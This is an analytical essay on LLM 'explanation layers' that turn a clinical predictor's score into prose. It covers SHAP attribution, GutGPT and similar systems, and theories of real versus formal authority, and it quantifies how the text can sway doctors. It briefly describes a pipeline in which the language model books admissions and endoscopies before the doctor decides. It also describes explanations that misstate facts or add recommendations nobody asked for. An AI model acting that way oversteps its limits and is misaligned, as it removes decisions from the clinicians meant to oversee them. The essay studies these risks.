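# Decision authority when a language model explains another model's output

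## How a stacked pipeline turns a score into advice

Hospitals, banks and security teams use statistical models to score the chance that a patient will need a transfusion, a borrower will default, or a login is an attack. For a long time, the person who had to act on the score got the number itself, perhaps with a chart. Since about 2023, developers have been adding a large language model that takes the score and writes a paragraph about it, often ending in a recommendation.

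In a stacked pipeline, one model, the predictor, produces a score, and a language model, the explanation layer, turns that score into text. A person usually still signs the decision but may read little except the text. The outcome could therefore depend on the score, the wording or the person's own judgment, and it is hard to tell from outside which of these determined it.

### From patient data to a cut-off

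GutGPT, a research system built at Yale for patients with bleeding from the gut, has most of the parts of a stacked pipeline. *Assessing the Usability of GutGPT* (Chan, You and colleagues, 2023) describes the system's predictor as a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. It uses age, sex, nursing assessments, laboratory results, medical history and medication from the electronic record to estimate the risk that the patient will need a transfusion or a procedure to stop the bleeding, or will die within 30 days.

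Someone then has to choose the level of risk at which a patient is admitted to hospital. Doctors already do this with simpler scores. Orpen-Palmer and Stanley (2023), in *A Review of Risk Scores within Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding*, note that most guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score for this, and that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. Moving any cut-off to reduce one kind of error increases another. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) treats the emergency doctor's choice as a prediction that fails if the hospital keeps someone who needed no urgent treatment or discharges someone who soon has to come back.

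GutGPT's developers set the cut-off low enough to catch 99% of the patients who would need hospital care or die, which caused many needless alarms. Rajashekar, Shin and colleagues (2024) report in *Human-Algorithmic Interaction Using a Large Language Model-Augmented Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support* that, at this setting, the predictor correctly cleared 46% of the patients who had neither outcome in the internal validation data, and only 33% in data from a different hospital. The system also uses the cut-off to convert the score into words. Patients below it are labelled "very low risk" and patients above it "not very low risk", so the second label covers both borderline cases and patients who are bleeding to death.

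### An invented patient and the arithmetic of SHAP

In this invented example, a man comes to an emergency department after passing black stools. To keep the arithmetic short, the hospital's predictor uses only haemoglobin, blood urea nitrogen and systolic blood pressure. *A Conceptual Bi-Dimensional Risk Assessment Framework in Bleeding Peptic Ulcers* lists all three as part of the Glasgow-Blatchford score. The man's haemoglobin is low, his urea is somewhat raised and his blood pressure is normal. The predictor estimates his risk of needing a hospital intervention at 0.12. The hospital admits patients whose risk is above 0.10, so he is slightly over the threshold.

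The predictor's expected output is 0.08 when nothing is known about the patient. (That is low for a real hospital. In the 14 studies that *Machine learning in the assessment and management of acute gastrointestinal bleeding* summarises, between 12% and 76% of patients needed an intervention.) For this man, the output is 0.12. A feature attribution divides the 0.04 increase among the inputs, giving each a number for how much it moved the output in this case.

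The commonest method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. They treat an explanation as a small model of its own, a sum in which each input is either present or absent:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here M is the number of inputs, z′ᵢ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is the attribution for that input, and φ₀ is the base value, the output to expect when no input is known. With every input present, the sum has to equal the predictor's actual output. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. For the invented patient, with haemoglobin, urea and blood pressure in that order, it gives:

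$$0.08 + 0.05 + 0.02 - 0.03 = 0.12$$

The +0.05 for haemoglobin is an average. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time and records how much the expected output changes at each step, which can depend on the order. Suppose the predictor gives low haemoglobin more weight when urea is also high, so that haemoglobin adds 0.04 if it comes before urea and 0.06 if it comes after. Haemoglobin comes before urea in half of the six possible orders of the three inputs, so the average is 0.05. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of attributions satisfies local accuracy and two further conditions: an absent input gets zero, and an input's attribution never falls when the predictor changes so that the input contributes more.

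SHAP's uniqueness is more limited than it sounds. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and SHAP's most consequential one concerns what it means for an input to be absent. A program can substitute values from other patients or infer the missing value from the known inputs. The two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent, which haemoglobin and blood pressure in a bleeding patient presumably are not.

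Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading attributions as causes. The +0.05 does not mean that a transfusion would cut the man's risk by five percentage points. The explained output may also be a logit, the logarithm of the odds, rather than a plain probability like the invented patient's. An increase in probability from 0.08 to 0.12 raises the logit by about 0.45. A language model that received "0.45" without a unit could easily report it as 45 percentage points.

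### Why developers put prose in place of the chart

SHAP results usually reach people as bar charts, and many people cannot read them. With more than 100 features the chart becomes unwieldy, as MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* puts it. GutGPT came with a dashboard of a different kind, with curves showing how each input affects the risk, and it ran into similar trouble: nine of the 31 doctors and medical students in the study by Rajashekar and colleagues reported difficulty interpreting the graphs. (One student preferred the dashboard, and trusted numbers more than words.)

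Two early systems set the pattern for replacing the chart with text. Both are outdated, since they ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but their prompts show what information the explanation layer receives and what its developers instruct it to do.

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) introduced XAIstories, the first of these pipelines. It gave GPT-4 a description of the data, the prediction, and a table with each input's value and SHAP value. The pipeline prompted GPT-4 to write a plausible, fluent story, in at most eight sentences, about why the model could have made the prediction. The story had to be based on the largest SHAP values and end with a summary. Martens and colleagues point out that a short text with a summary can be more persuasive.

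Lay readers found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases. In a separate test with 68 people, 83.8% picked the right one-sentence summary of a credit assessment after reading a story, compared with 33.8% after looking at a SHAP plot. The gap was smaller on two other tasks: 16 points on a question about the effect of changing two inputs, and 6 points, which could be chance, on matching a statement to the explanation. When participants made the credit decision themselves, 44.1% agreed with the model in each condition.

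How convincing a story is is a poor guide to whether it is right. The paper's sample loan story describes the applicant as living in "their own house", but the data table above it lists the housing as rented. Five of the data scientists surveyed complained that the stories made similar assumptions, which one called "postulating beyond the facts".

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) asked less of the language model, prompting it to convert an existing explanation into a readable narrative. The prompt supplies the explanation as a list of triples: feature name, feature value and SHAP contribution. In the published example, the predictor estimates house prices, and one triple gives a living area of 2,090 square feet with a contribution of 16,382.07. In the resulting sentence, the living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400. A line of context about what the predictor estimates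 helps supply the unit, which was missing from the bare "0.45" above.

A second language model call, the GRADER, scores each narrative for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness, and a deployed system can show the chart instead when the score is too low. Accuracy averaged 4.0 out of 4 and fluency 2.5 when the prompt contained no sample narratives. With five handwritten samples, fluency rose to 3.6 but accuracy fell to 3.1, although some of the low accuracy marks were the GRADER's mistakes.

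Explingo's code selects the features with the largest contributions before the language model receives anything. Kalyan Veeramachaneni, the senior researcher on Explingo, told MIT News that prose relieves designers of having to choose which features to show, but this seems only half true. Someone still makes that choice in the code, where readers of the explanation are less likely to notice it.

Recent work mostly supports the preference for prose. *NEURON* (2026) scored written clinical narratives at 0.807 on a set of human-aligned criteria, against 0.558 for the raw SHAP output, and the narratives still covered 94% of the total attribution. *CHiRPE* (2026), which looks for signs of psychosis risk in interview transcripts, added narrative summaries to its SHAP charts after its developers consulted clinicians. But in a small pilot reported in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps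 Pipelines* (2026), ten doctors gave SHAP's global plots 4.5 out of 5, the highest rating of any format they saw. Global plots summarise a predictor's behaviour over all patients and are simpler to take in than a breakdown of one case, so clinicians may object to certain charts more than to charts in general.

### Four jobs for the language model

The integrator, the party that connects the two models and writes the prompt, can give the explanation layer quite different work. For the man with black stools, the lightest job is restating the output:

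> The predicted risk is 12%, above the hospital's cut-off of 10%. Low haemoglobin raised it by five points and urea by two. Normal blood pressure lowered it by three.

Anyone with access to the predictor's output can check each of these statements. Tests of faithfulness check how accurately an explanation reports what the predictor computed. In *Redefining Digital Health Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2023) used GPT-4 as the front end of a heart-disease predictor. GPT-4 reported a patient's risk as 4.2% and attributed this mainly to her age and family history.

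Interpreting goes further by adding information that is not in the predictor's output. A language model might write, "Low haemoglobin with raised urea suggests that he has been bleeding from the stomach or duodenum for some time." This may be sound medicine, but the predictor has no output for where a patient is bleeding or for how long, so those details come from the language model's training. Developers often want this kind of interpretation. *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026) describes a system that screens for cognitive impairment from speech. One language model interprets the SHAP scores of individual words, and a later stage combines that interpretation with measured features of the patient's language into a clinical report.

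An integrator can also ask for an interpretation and leave the attributions out of the prompt. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the patient's data and the predicted probability of death, but no SHAP values. They then compared the reasons it wrote with the three inputs that had moved the predictor most. On a scale where 1 means identical lists and 0 means nothing in common, the average overlap was 0.171. (Two lists of three with one shared item would score 0.2.) Half the cases had no overlap. The study used a very small model and only 14 cases, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, the low overlap is unsurprising, because the text gave reasons for calling the patient high-risk and the prompt didn't show which inputs had moved the predictor.

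The third job is recommending an action, such as "Admit him and arrange an endoscopy within 24 hours." Admission follows from the cut-off, but the recommendation for an endoscopy, an examination of the gut with a camera, has to come from a guideline or from the language model's training. Imrie and colleagues connected their system to the British national guidelines to supply such recommendations.

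GutGPT handles risk and treatment separately. One component reports the predicted risk, another retrieves passages from the American College of Gastroenterology's guidelines, and a classifier sends each question to one of them. Rajashekar and colleagues logged users' questions, including "should i admit this patient", which belongs to both components. For questions that span categories, another language model merges the material into one reply.

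When the language model can also act, it requests the bed and books the endoscopy itself, without waiting for the doctor to decide. The doctor approves the order afterwards, or reviews it only if something looks wrong.

In practice these jobs overlap. A language model that writes "12%" is restating the output, but one that writes "a worrying 12%" has begun to interpret it, and a tired reader may well take that phrase as a recommendation.

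### A language model that explains its own answer

Much of the debate about AI explanations concerns a different arrangement, in which one language model gives both an answer and the reasons for it. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026), for example, uses prompts that assign the model the role of a medical risk expert, supply a person's details, and request a short explanation followed by a probability between 0 and 1. There is no separate predictor or cut-off computed elsewhere, so whether the stated reasons match the process that produced the number depends on what happens inside a single model.

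In a stacked pipeline, the score exists before the language model writes anything. The invented patient's score of 0.12 and its three attributions are stored in a log, so an auditor can compare the text with them. This separation also allows a failure that the single model does not have, in which the score is right and the attributions are sound but the text can still lead the reader to a different conclusion.

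### The signature

At the end of the pipeline, a doctor reads the screen and signs. The integrator's design determines whether the score of 0.12 appears in large type above the paragraph, behind a link, or not at all.

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves, so that a person follows wrong advice or misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. Rajashekar and colleagues describe its clinical form as over-reliance, where errors arise when clinicians leave verification and safety checks to the tool.

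Suppose the doctor reads the paragraph, agrees with it, admits the man with black stools and books the endoscopy. It is unclear who made the decision. The predictor produced the score of 0.12, the hospital chose 0.10 as the cut-off, the integrator wrote the prompt, the language model added the recommendation for an endoscopy, and the doctor's name is on the order.

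## What it takes to be the real decision maker

The doctor who signs the order for the man with black stools has formal authority, the right to decide whether the patient stays in hospital. Someone else may have real authority, which is effective control over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the examples of shareholders, who have limited control over their board, and top executives, who often approve whatever projects the divisions send them.

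### Why a superior approves what she has not checked

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. At the start neither knows which projects are good, and at least one is so bad that the superior would rather do nothing than pick at random. The subordinate investigates and proposes the project he likes best. The superior can also spend time and effort investigating, and she can always overrule him.

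Suppose the best project is worth 100 to a boss, and her subordinate's favourite is worth 80 to her on average, because their interests mostly coincide. If she has investigated, she picks the project worth 100, whatever he proposed. If she hasn't, she can guess and risk disaster, do nothing for a payoff of 0, or approve his proposal for an expected 80, so she approves it. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. In their model it is the rational choice, and it gives the subordinate real authority even though he has no right to decide.

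How often this happens depends on what she gains by checking:

$$(1 - \alpha e)B$$

B is the value of the superior's best project, α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite project, and e is the chance that he has learned enough to propose one. With B at 100, α at 0.8 and e at 1, checking gains her 20. With α at 0.95, it gains her 5. A good adviser therefore gets less scrutiny than a poor one, and a bad proposal from a good adviser is more likely to get through. A superior also checks less when she has many subordinates, because she has less attention for each, and when she has to act soon, because she stops investigating earlier.

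An emergency doctor with a full waiting room is in much the same position. She would have to open the score, the attributions and the notes to check the paragraph about her patient, but she can approve it with one click. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies the distinction to firms that use AI, and proposes measuring whether front-line workers can act on AI recommendations themselves or whether the output goes to a supervisor. This would mostly measure formal authority, because a worker with full permission to use her own judgment may still approve everything.

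The model of a superior and a subordinate fits a language model less well in one respect. A human subordinate investigates harder when the superior interferes less, so the superior gets something in return for giving up control. A doctor gets no such return for leaving a language model's text alone, because checking the text does not reduce the work that goes into producing it.

Aghion and Tirole also describe how the superior can protect herself. If one of the plausible projects would harm her, she can withhold approval until the subordinate produces evidence that rules it out. This works only with "hard" information, which she can verify. The patient's logged score and attributions are hard, while a sentence about how long he has probably been bleeding is soft, at least until someone examines him.

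All this explains why the doctor signs, but it doesn't settle whether she gives up control to the predictor or to the explanation layer, because she approves the work of both with the same click.

### Sixty convictions from thirty guilty defendants

Whoever chooses what a reader learns can have a lot of control over the reader's decision, even if the reader is rational and every report is true. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts when guilt is more likely than innocence, and the model assumes she also convicts when the two are equally likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

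With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts 30. But the prosecutor can choose the investigation, by deciding whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, as long as he reports the result honestly. His best choice is one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven of the innocent. It therefore points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees that result, she calculates:

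$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{result}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7}} = 0.5$$

That is just enough, and she convicts all 60. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, and she still does best by convicting.

Several of the example's assumptions carry over to a stacked pipeline. A true message can group very different cases together, as GutGPT's label "not very low risk" does. The decision is yes or no and depends on a threshold. The integrator sets the rule for producing messages in advance, by writing the prompt before the patient arrives. Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples of such a commitment include a rating agency that chooses a procedure for scoring hospitals.

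The assumption of honest reporting carries over less well, because a language model can get the facts wrong, as GPT-4 did when it gave a tenant his own house. The assumption that the reader knows the rule is weaker still, since few doctors will have seen the prompt. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender cannot gain more from other forms of communication with a rational receiver, so the prosecutor can get at most 60 convictions from a judge who understands what she is reading. If the judge wrongly believed that the tests never implicate the innocent, the prosecutor could order tests that implicate everyone, and the judge would convict all 100.

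A language model can be the real decision maker without having a motive like the prosecutor's. The judge's calculation uses only how often each result occurs among guilty and innocent defendants, so she would convict the same 60 if a careless laboratory had produced those frequencies by accident. The motive explains why the investigation is the one that suits the prosecutor best. If nobody has tuned the model's text towards a goal, the text could push readers in either direction, or hardly at all. The example therefore shows that a text can have this much control, but not how often one does.

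The wording of a message can also change the decision. In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extend the prosecutor's model with "framing", a message that is the same whatever the facts are and that shifts the reader's belief before any evidence arrives. They prove that, when the rule for reporting evidence is fixed, a tiny shift in that belief can cause a jump in the outcome. For example, if framing lowers the judge's starting belief from 30% to 29%, the same test result raises it only to 48.8%, so she acquits everyone and convictions fall from 60 to 0. Similarly, "a worrying 12%" and "12%" may lead to different decisions for a patient just above a cut-off.

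### Changing the text, then the score

For a given class of cases, the de facto decision maker is whichever of the predictor, the explanation layer and the person makes the most difference to the decisions. An evaluator can measure the effect of each one's contribution by changing it, keeping everything earlier in the pipeline the same, letting everything later respond, and counting how many decisions change.

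The definition concerns classes of cases because single cases are hard to test. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) counts an AI as the cause of a decision if the decision in that instance would have been different without it. But a doctor who has read the paragraph cannot decide again as if they had not read it, so an experiment has to compare groups.

Here is such an experiment on the invented patient, with made-up results. Four groups of 100 doctors read his file. The screen shows the risk and, below it, either a plain restatement of the predictor's output or the pipeline's actual text, which recommends admission. The table shows how many doctors admit him.

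| Risk shown | Plain restatement | Pipeline's own text |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 40 | 70 |
| 18% | 50 | 80 |

Changing the text while keeping the score fixed moves admissions by 30 in 100, compared with 10 in 100 when the risk rises from 12% to 18% and the wording stays the same. For these patients, the text therefore has three times the effect of the score. When the score changes, any figure quoted in the text has to change with it, or the doctors would still be reading the old one.

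The comparison depends on how large the two changes are. Both 12% and 18% are above the hospital's 10% cut-off, so a doctor who strictly followed the hospital's rule would treat the man the same at either risk. If lowering the risk to 8%, with the plain restatement, cut admissions from 40 to 5, the score would have changed 35 decisions, more than the text did. Such a result is valid for a stated range of risks, which should match the patients doctors actually see. The groups also need to be bigger than 100, because the margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 14 points either way.

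The doctors' own contribution should also be tested, by showing the same screen to different doctors. At a score of 12% with the pipeline's text, 70 of 100 doctors admit the man, so two doctors picked at random disagree about 42 times in 100. Some of that disagreement is presumably noise, since one doctor may decide differently on different days. The text affects the decision more than the score does here, but it has not clearly replaced the doctors' judgment. If the text had raised admissions from 40 to 95, two doctors would disagree fewer than 10 times in 100, and the explanation layer would be the de facto decision maker.

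Douer and Meyer's *Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) estimates a person's average causal contribution over many possible events. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), they measured this contribution in two laboratory experiments with a simple decision aid. They caution that people may misjudge how much they contribute, which is a reason not to settle how much doctors contribute by asking them.

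*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that covers half of the test, changing the text while the prediction stays the same. Its 320 participants judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also read a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The researchers used only cases in which GPT-4o gave the same prediction under all three explanation prompts. People followed the prediction significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with none, but their accuracy did not change. The researchers did not vary the prediction while keeping the text the same, and they used a single model to both predict and explain. The experiment shows that text can change decisions, but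 not whether the text or the prediction influences them more.

### Why agreement rates mislead

Hospitals are more likely to have a simpler figure, the share of cases in which the doctor's decision matched the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found eight that reported this agreement rate. The rate does not distinguish people who changed their minds from people who would have made the same decision anyway.

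Suppose two doctors each see 100 patients and end up agreeing with the AI on 91. The first doctor's initial decisions matched the AI's advice in 85 cases, and she switched to the AI's advice in 6 of the other 15. The second doctor's matched in 55 cases, and he switched in 36 of the other 45. Their final agreement rates are identical, but when the AI disagreed with their initial decisions, she switched 40% of the time and he switched 80% of the time.

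*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case where a person's first decision already matched the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore calculates acceptance only from cases where the person initially disagreed with the advice. For experiments that recorded no first decision, it compares people who received advice with a control group that received none. An ordinary hospital log contains neither a first decision nor a control group.

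For numerical judgments, researchers often use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A doctor who first puts the man's risk at 6%, sees the predictor's 12% and settles on 9% has moved halfway towards the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. In forecasting tasks reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the average weight was 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Those averages leave out rounds where the advice was close to the first forecast, because dividing by a small gap makes the weight erratic. The result evidently depends a good deal on the averaging method, since one that gives more influence to rounds with a wide gap produced weights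 of 0.65 and 0.55 for the two AIs, respectively.

It also measures a change of estimate, which may not change the decision. The doctor who moved from 6% to 9% is still below the 10% cut-off and sends the man home. A colleague who started at 9% and also moved halfway would reach 10.5% and admit him. In a stacked pipeline, the advice arrives as a score and a text together, so a single weight can't separate their effects. It would help to measure the weight with the score alone and again with the text added. If it rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the text would account for the difference.

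Ratings of how convincing a text is are an even poorer measure of its influence. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people discuss a donation with a chatbot or another person, or decide without advice. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donations were no different.

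### Amplification, substitution and filtering

An explanation layer can change decisions in three ways, and each gives real authority to a different part of the pipeline.

**Amplification** means that people follow the predictor more than they would follow its bare output. The 30 extra admissions in the table are amplification, because a risk of 12% is above the cut-off and so already implies admission. Suppose that at 8% the pipeline would write that the man can go home, and that only 10 doctors in 100 would then admit him. Changing the score, and the text with it, would move admissions from 70 to 10, twice the effect of the text alone. The predictor would then determine the outcome and the text would lead doctors to follow it, so authority would have passed from the doctors to the predictor. Amplification is also the only one of the three that Marusich and colleagues could have detected,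 since their explanations always supported the prediction.

**Substitution** occurs when the explanation layer recommends something the predictor's output does not imply, and people follow the recommendation. In a crude case, the text advises sending the man home at 12%. More likely, it recommends an endoscopy, which does not follow from the score. If 60 doctors in 100 book the endoscopy when the text suggests it and 25 when it does not, the explanation layer accounts for 35 of the 60 bookings. Substitution moves authority from the predictor to the explanation layer, and an audit of the score's accuracy alone would not detect it.

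With **filtering**, the explanation layer determines which cases or facts the person sees. It might leave the man's blood thinner out of its summary, or put him at the bottom of a list that nobody finishes, even if every sentence on the screen is true. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) defines its title term as computational systems that people use to exercise power over others by substantially determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options are. Filtering fits the first and last of these. It is also the hardest of the three mechanisms to measure, because a doctor who never sees a case makes no decision that can be counted. Measuring its effect requires a comparison with doctors who read the complete file or list.

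### Hard cases

Suppose the explanation layer writes only "The predicted risk is 12%" and the doctor sees nothing else on the screen. The predictor is the de facto decision maker, because replacing that sentence with another accurate restatement of the score should make almost no difference. Replacing "12%" with "2%" would sharply reduce admissions, but it isn't a fair test because it changes the score the doctor receives, and the definition requires everything earlier in the pipeline to stay the same. If the language model misreports one score in fifty, though, the explanation layer may well be deciding the cases it misreports.

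A second doctor always agrees with the pipeline, and the pipeline has always been right. She may judge each case herself and reach the same answer, or she may defer, which means following advice whether or not it is right in the case at hand. Her record is consistent with both because the advice has never been wrong. Showing her some wrong advice in a test would distinguish them. If she rejects that advice, she has kept real authority. Accepting it would mean she gave up that authority some time ago.

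The version of her who judges for herself raises a problem for counting causes. She would have admitted the man without the text, and suppose the text would have led her to admit him if her own judgment had failed. Then neither her judgment nor the text was necessary for the admission. Douer and Meyer describe an existing measure for such cases, which assigns a contributor a causal share of 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before that contributor makes the difference. Her judgment makes the difference after one change, removing the text, so its share is one half. By the same reasoning, the text's share is also one half. That seems fair for one past decision, but it depends on knowing exactly what would have happened otherwise, which is rarely possible, so Douer and Meyer prefer averages.

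The last case is a doctor who could overrule the pipeline but never does. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from forbearance, in which an informed superior lets minor matters go and intervenes only when the stakes are high. A senior doctor who accepts a slightly cautious admission but would block a dangerous discharge still has real authority over discharges, even if the log shows no overrulings. Aghion and Tirole also warn against counting overrulings, because subordinates stop proposing what they expect their superior to reject. Similarly, if the integrator edits the pipeline's prompt after doctors complain, overrulings can disappear because the pipeline now does what the doctors wanted.

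The real decision maker needs more than permission to overrule. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. A doctor who has two minutes per patient and must click a link to see the score can't adequately inspect the evidence, even if hospital policy gives her the right to disagree.

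### The objection that influence is not authority

Some readers will think that the whole idea of a de facto decision maker confuses two things. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Authority over a decision is a recognised right to make it, and whoever holds that right has to answer for how they use it.
2. A language model has no such right and cannot answer for anything.
3. Whatever changes a decision without that right only influences the person who decides, as a weather forecast influences a farmer.
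4. So the doctor makes the decision, under more or less influence, and the explanation layer never does.

The first premise is true of formal authority. Aghion and Tirole use "real authority" to mean effective control, and replacing the term with "control" throughout would not change any measurement.

The second premise is also right, but it matters less than it seems to. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) observes that an organisation's rules can give machine outputs authority, although the system does not hold authority as a person in a role does. For example, a hospital could require doctors to justify in writing any departure from the recommendation. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) predicts that, even without such a rule, users may come to defer to systems they believe to be more competent, which would create an informal hierarchy.

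The argument fails at its third premise. The farmer combines the forecast with what he knows about his soil, his crop and his debts, and another farmer with the same forecast may well do something else. Suppose instead that nearly every farmer followed the forecast, had no practical way to check it, and would have done the opposite if the forecast had been different. It would be correct to say that the forecast influenced them, but this would hide the fact that anyone who wanted different harvests would have to change the forecast. The intervention test measures where a pipeline falls between these two situations.

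Part of the objection still holds. "Decision maker" suggests someone who weighs options and chooses, and a language model can control an outcome without doing either. Calling a model the decision maker therefore doesn't establish blame, which needs a separate argument. The label may also overlook people who control the model. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* warns that AI systems can hide where control lies, and that providers may keep more influence than they publicly admit. If rewriting the prompt would change 30 admissions in 100, the integrator who wrote it, and who has probably never seen a patient, has a share of the real authority.

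## What the explanation layer can change between score and text

The integrator writes the prompt, but the prompt leaves much of the explanation open. For the man with black stools, the explanation layer receives a risk of 0.12, a cut-off of 0.10 and a short table of attributions, and many different paragraphs would fit those numbers. The man and the readings in the table below are invented.

| Input | Reading | SHAP value |
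|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin | 11.8 g/dL (low) | +0.05 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 124 mmHg (normal) | −0.03 |
| Blood urea nitrogen | 22 mg/dL (slightly raised) | +0.02 |

Developers usually sort such a table by size and ignore the sign, which is why blood pressure comes second.

### What the prompt leaves open

A predictor may have dozens of inputs, but a paragraph has room for only a few. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models a person's profile and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, and prompted them to explain an unfavourable decision. The texts nearly always mentioned those three inputs, along with between 2.5% and 14.2% of the others, depending on the model. Whether they mentioned an input could depend on its value. Among explanations of rejected law school applications, 45% mentioned undergraduate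 grades when the grades were above the average for accepted applicants, and 25% did when they were below it. Harmless additions also take up space. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a statement that gender or race had played no part, its law school texts mentioned 10.7% of the other inputs, compared with 23.6% when it didn't.

An explanation can list inputs in order of importance and still mislead readers about which matters most with a single phrase. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a text about a student's exam prospects that listed four inputs in the right order but introduced the last and least important one with "most critically".

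The explanation layer may also turn the probability into a word. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, prompted 19 language models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 probability words. The models ranked the words as people do, but their average for "possible" was about 51, compared with about 37 for people. People also disagree about that word, with some placing it near zero and others near fifty. A doctor who reads that the man will "possibly" need an intervention may therefore assume a risk quite different from 12%.

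Probability words also have a direction. In the award lecture *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, Teigen (2025) recalls asking students about a lottery with 1,000 tickets and a single top prize of $1,000. Most completed both "it is possible to win ..." and "it is almost impossible to win ..." with $1,000. Both sentences are true, but the first draws attention to winning and the second to losing. Teigen reports that people hear such phrases as recommendations, and will try a treatment that has "some possibility" of helping but not one whose benefit is "somewhat uncertain".

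The explanation layer can also add a causal story. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, instructed their language models to suggest why each input might have had its effect. In one example, about football, a team's fouls lower its chance of an award "because aggressive play is generally not appreciated". The SHAP table contains the number of fouls and their effect on the score, but the reason comes from the language model. People make this kind of leap too. Sarpong and Commey found that some published papers contain the causal reading they warn against.

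An explanation is more likely to leave out a prediction's uncertainty than to misstate its probability. In the texts that Van den Bulck and colleagues tested, four of the five models always stated the predicted probability correctly, and the fifth made errors on only one dataset. But a predictor usually outputs only a number, so the language model has no information about how far off the 12% might be unless the integrator describes in the prompt how the predictor performed at other hospitals.

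Finally, the text may recommend something, such as an endoscopy, for which the predictor has no output.

### Three accurate explanations of one man

The following three texts use this freedom in different ways.

> His risk of needing a hospital intervention is 12%, above the cut-off of 10%. A low haemoglobin of 11.8 raises the risk most and suggests he has already lost a significant amount of blood. His systolic pressure of 124 lowers it, although blood pressure often stays normal until late in a bleed. A urea of 22 raises it a little and fits bleeding from the stomach. Admit him and arrange an endoscopy within 24 hours.

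> He is unlikely to need a hospital intervention. His risk is 12%, close to the cut-off of 10%. His haemoglobin of 11.8 raises the risk most, but mild anaemia is common and may be long-standing. His systolic pressure of 124 is reassuring and lowers the risk. A urea of 22 raises it a little and may only mean he is dehydrated. He can go home and have an endoscopy as an outpatient this week.

> His risk of needing a hospital intervention is 12% and the cut-off is 10%, so the estimate alone is not enough to decide. His haemoglobin of 11.8 raises the risk most, but one reading cannot show whether it is falling. His systolic pressure of 124 lowers the risk for now, and his urea of 22 raises it a little. Keep him in the department and repeat the haemoglobin in six hours before deciding.

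All three texts give the right probability, readings, directions and order. Their medical remarks are also sound as general statements: blood pressure can stay normal during a bleed, anaemia can be old, and dehydration raises urea. Yet a doctor would admit the man, send him home or keep him waiting depending on which text they followed.

### Three gaps between the patient and the paragraph

An explanation described as faithful can still be wrong about the patient, because errors can enter at three points and faithfulness tests usually cover only one.

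The predictor itself may be wrong. If a quarter of the patients who score 12% turn out to need an intervention, the sentence "his risk is 12%" reports the score accurately but misleads the doctor. A predictor can also be less accurate for one set of patients than for another, as GutGPT's weaker results at a second hospital illustrate.

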